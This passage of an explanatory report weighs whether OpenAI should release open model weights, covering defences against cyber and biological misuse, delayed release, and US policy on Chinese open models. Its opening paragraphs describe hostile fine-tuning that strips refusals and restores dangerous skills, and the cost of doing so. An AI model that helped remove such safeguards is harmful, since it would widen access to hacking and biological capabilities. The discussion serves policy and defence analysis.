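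This tamper-resistant training would help with both refusals and dangerous skills if it worked, but the best defences that Casper and colleagues reviewed had withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A defence that raised the cost of retraining from $10,000 to $100,000, for example, would still deter many hobbyists, but not the attacker in OpenAI's study, who had at least $1 million for computing. OpenAI could use malicious fine-tuning to test whether a new defence was good enough.

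A developer could also filter the training data, since an attacker cannot restore missing knowledge just by removing refusals. In biology, filtering worked much better for O'Brien's team than for OpenAI, which halved gpt-oss's biology text. Filtering is less promising in cybersecurity because writing software and attacking it draw on the same knowledge of programming. Removing enough of that knowledge to make a model bad at hacking would probably also make it bad at programming.

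OpenAI could also wait and publish an older model. The best open models are only about three months behind, so a leading OpenAI model from a year ago would probably add little to what is already available. But waiting does not make the model less capable. OpenAI would have to go back about ten months, to before February 2026, to find a leading model that it did not treat as High in cybersecurity. For biology, it would have to go back nearly 17 months, to before ChatGPT agent. A smaller recent model might be a better choice if it stayed below High after retraining.

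Delay is more useful if people spend the time improving their defences. OpenAI is giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, then expanding access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model, a later open release would do less damage. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, though, and biological defences take longer to build than software updates. Wallace and colleagues also called for more investment in technologies that make society more resilient to both cyber and biological threats.

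### Would restraint by OpenAI change much?

If Chinese companies will soon publish equally capable models, OpenAI may achieve little by keeping its own weights private. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said the model beat all competitors except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to 观察者网 (Guancha).

The measured gaps suggest that withholding the weights of OpenAI's best model still delays attackers. If OpenAI released them now, attackers would get the model's general abilities about three months sooner and its hacking abilities perhaps six or seven months sooner. Software companies could repair many flaws in that time. Withholding a model only slightly ahead of existing open ones has less benefit.

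Chinese progress may also depend partly on American models. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the distillation claim is true, keeping weights private does not fully prevent competitors from copying a model's abilities, because they can train on its answers. American companies would also have some influence over how quickly open models improve, since they can try to detect and block distillation.

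### The American debate over open models

The Trump administration discussed restricting Chinese open models several times in 2025 and 2026, including after Kimi K3 came out. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists options such as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have effectively required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) pointed out that a ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce.

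According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

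These proposals target Chinese models, so they would not prevent OpenAI from releasing another open model. They could increase demand for one, since companies that gave up Qwen or Kimi would need a replacement. They would also reduce competition for OpenAI's paid services. 观察者网 reported that an anonymous source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies suggested to the government every three to five months that it ban open models. The source did not name the labs, so this is not evidence that OpenAI was one of them.

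American restrictions on Chinese models should not change how OpenAI applies the marginal test. A law-abiding company might stop using Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an attacker could still download it or get a copy from someone who has it.
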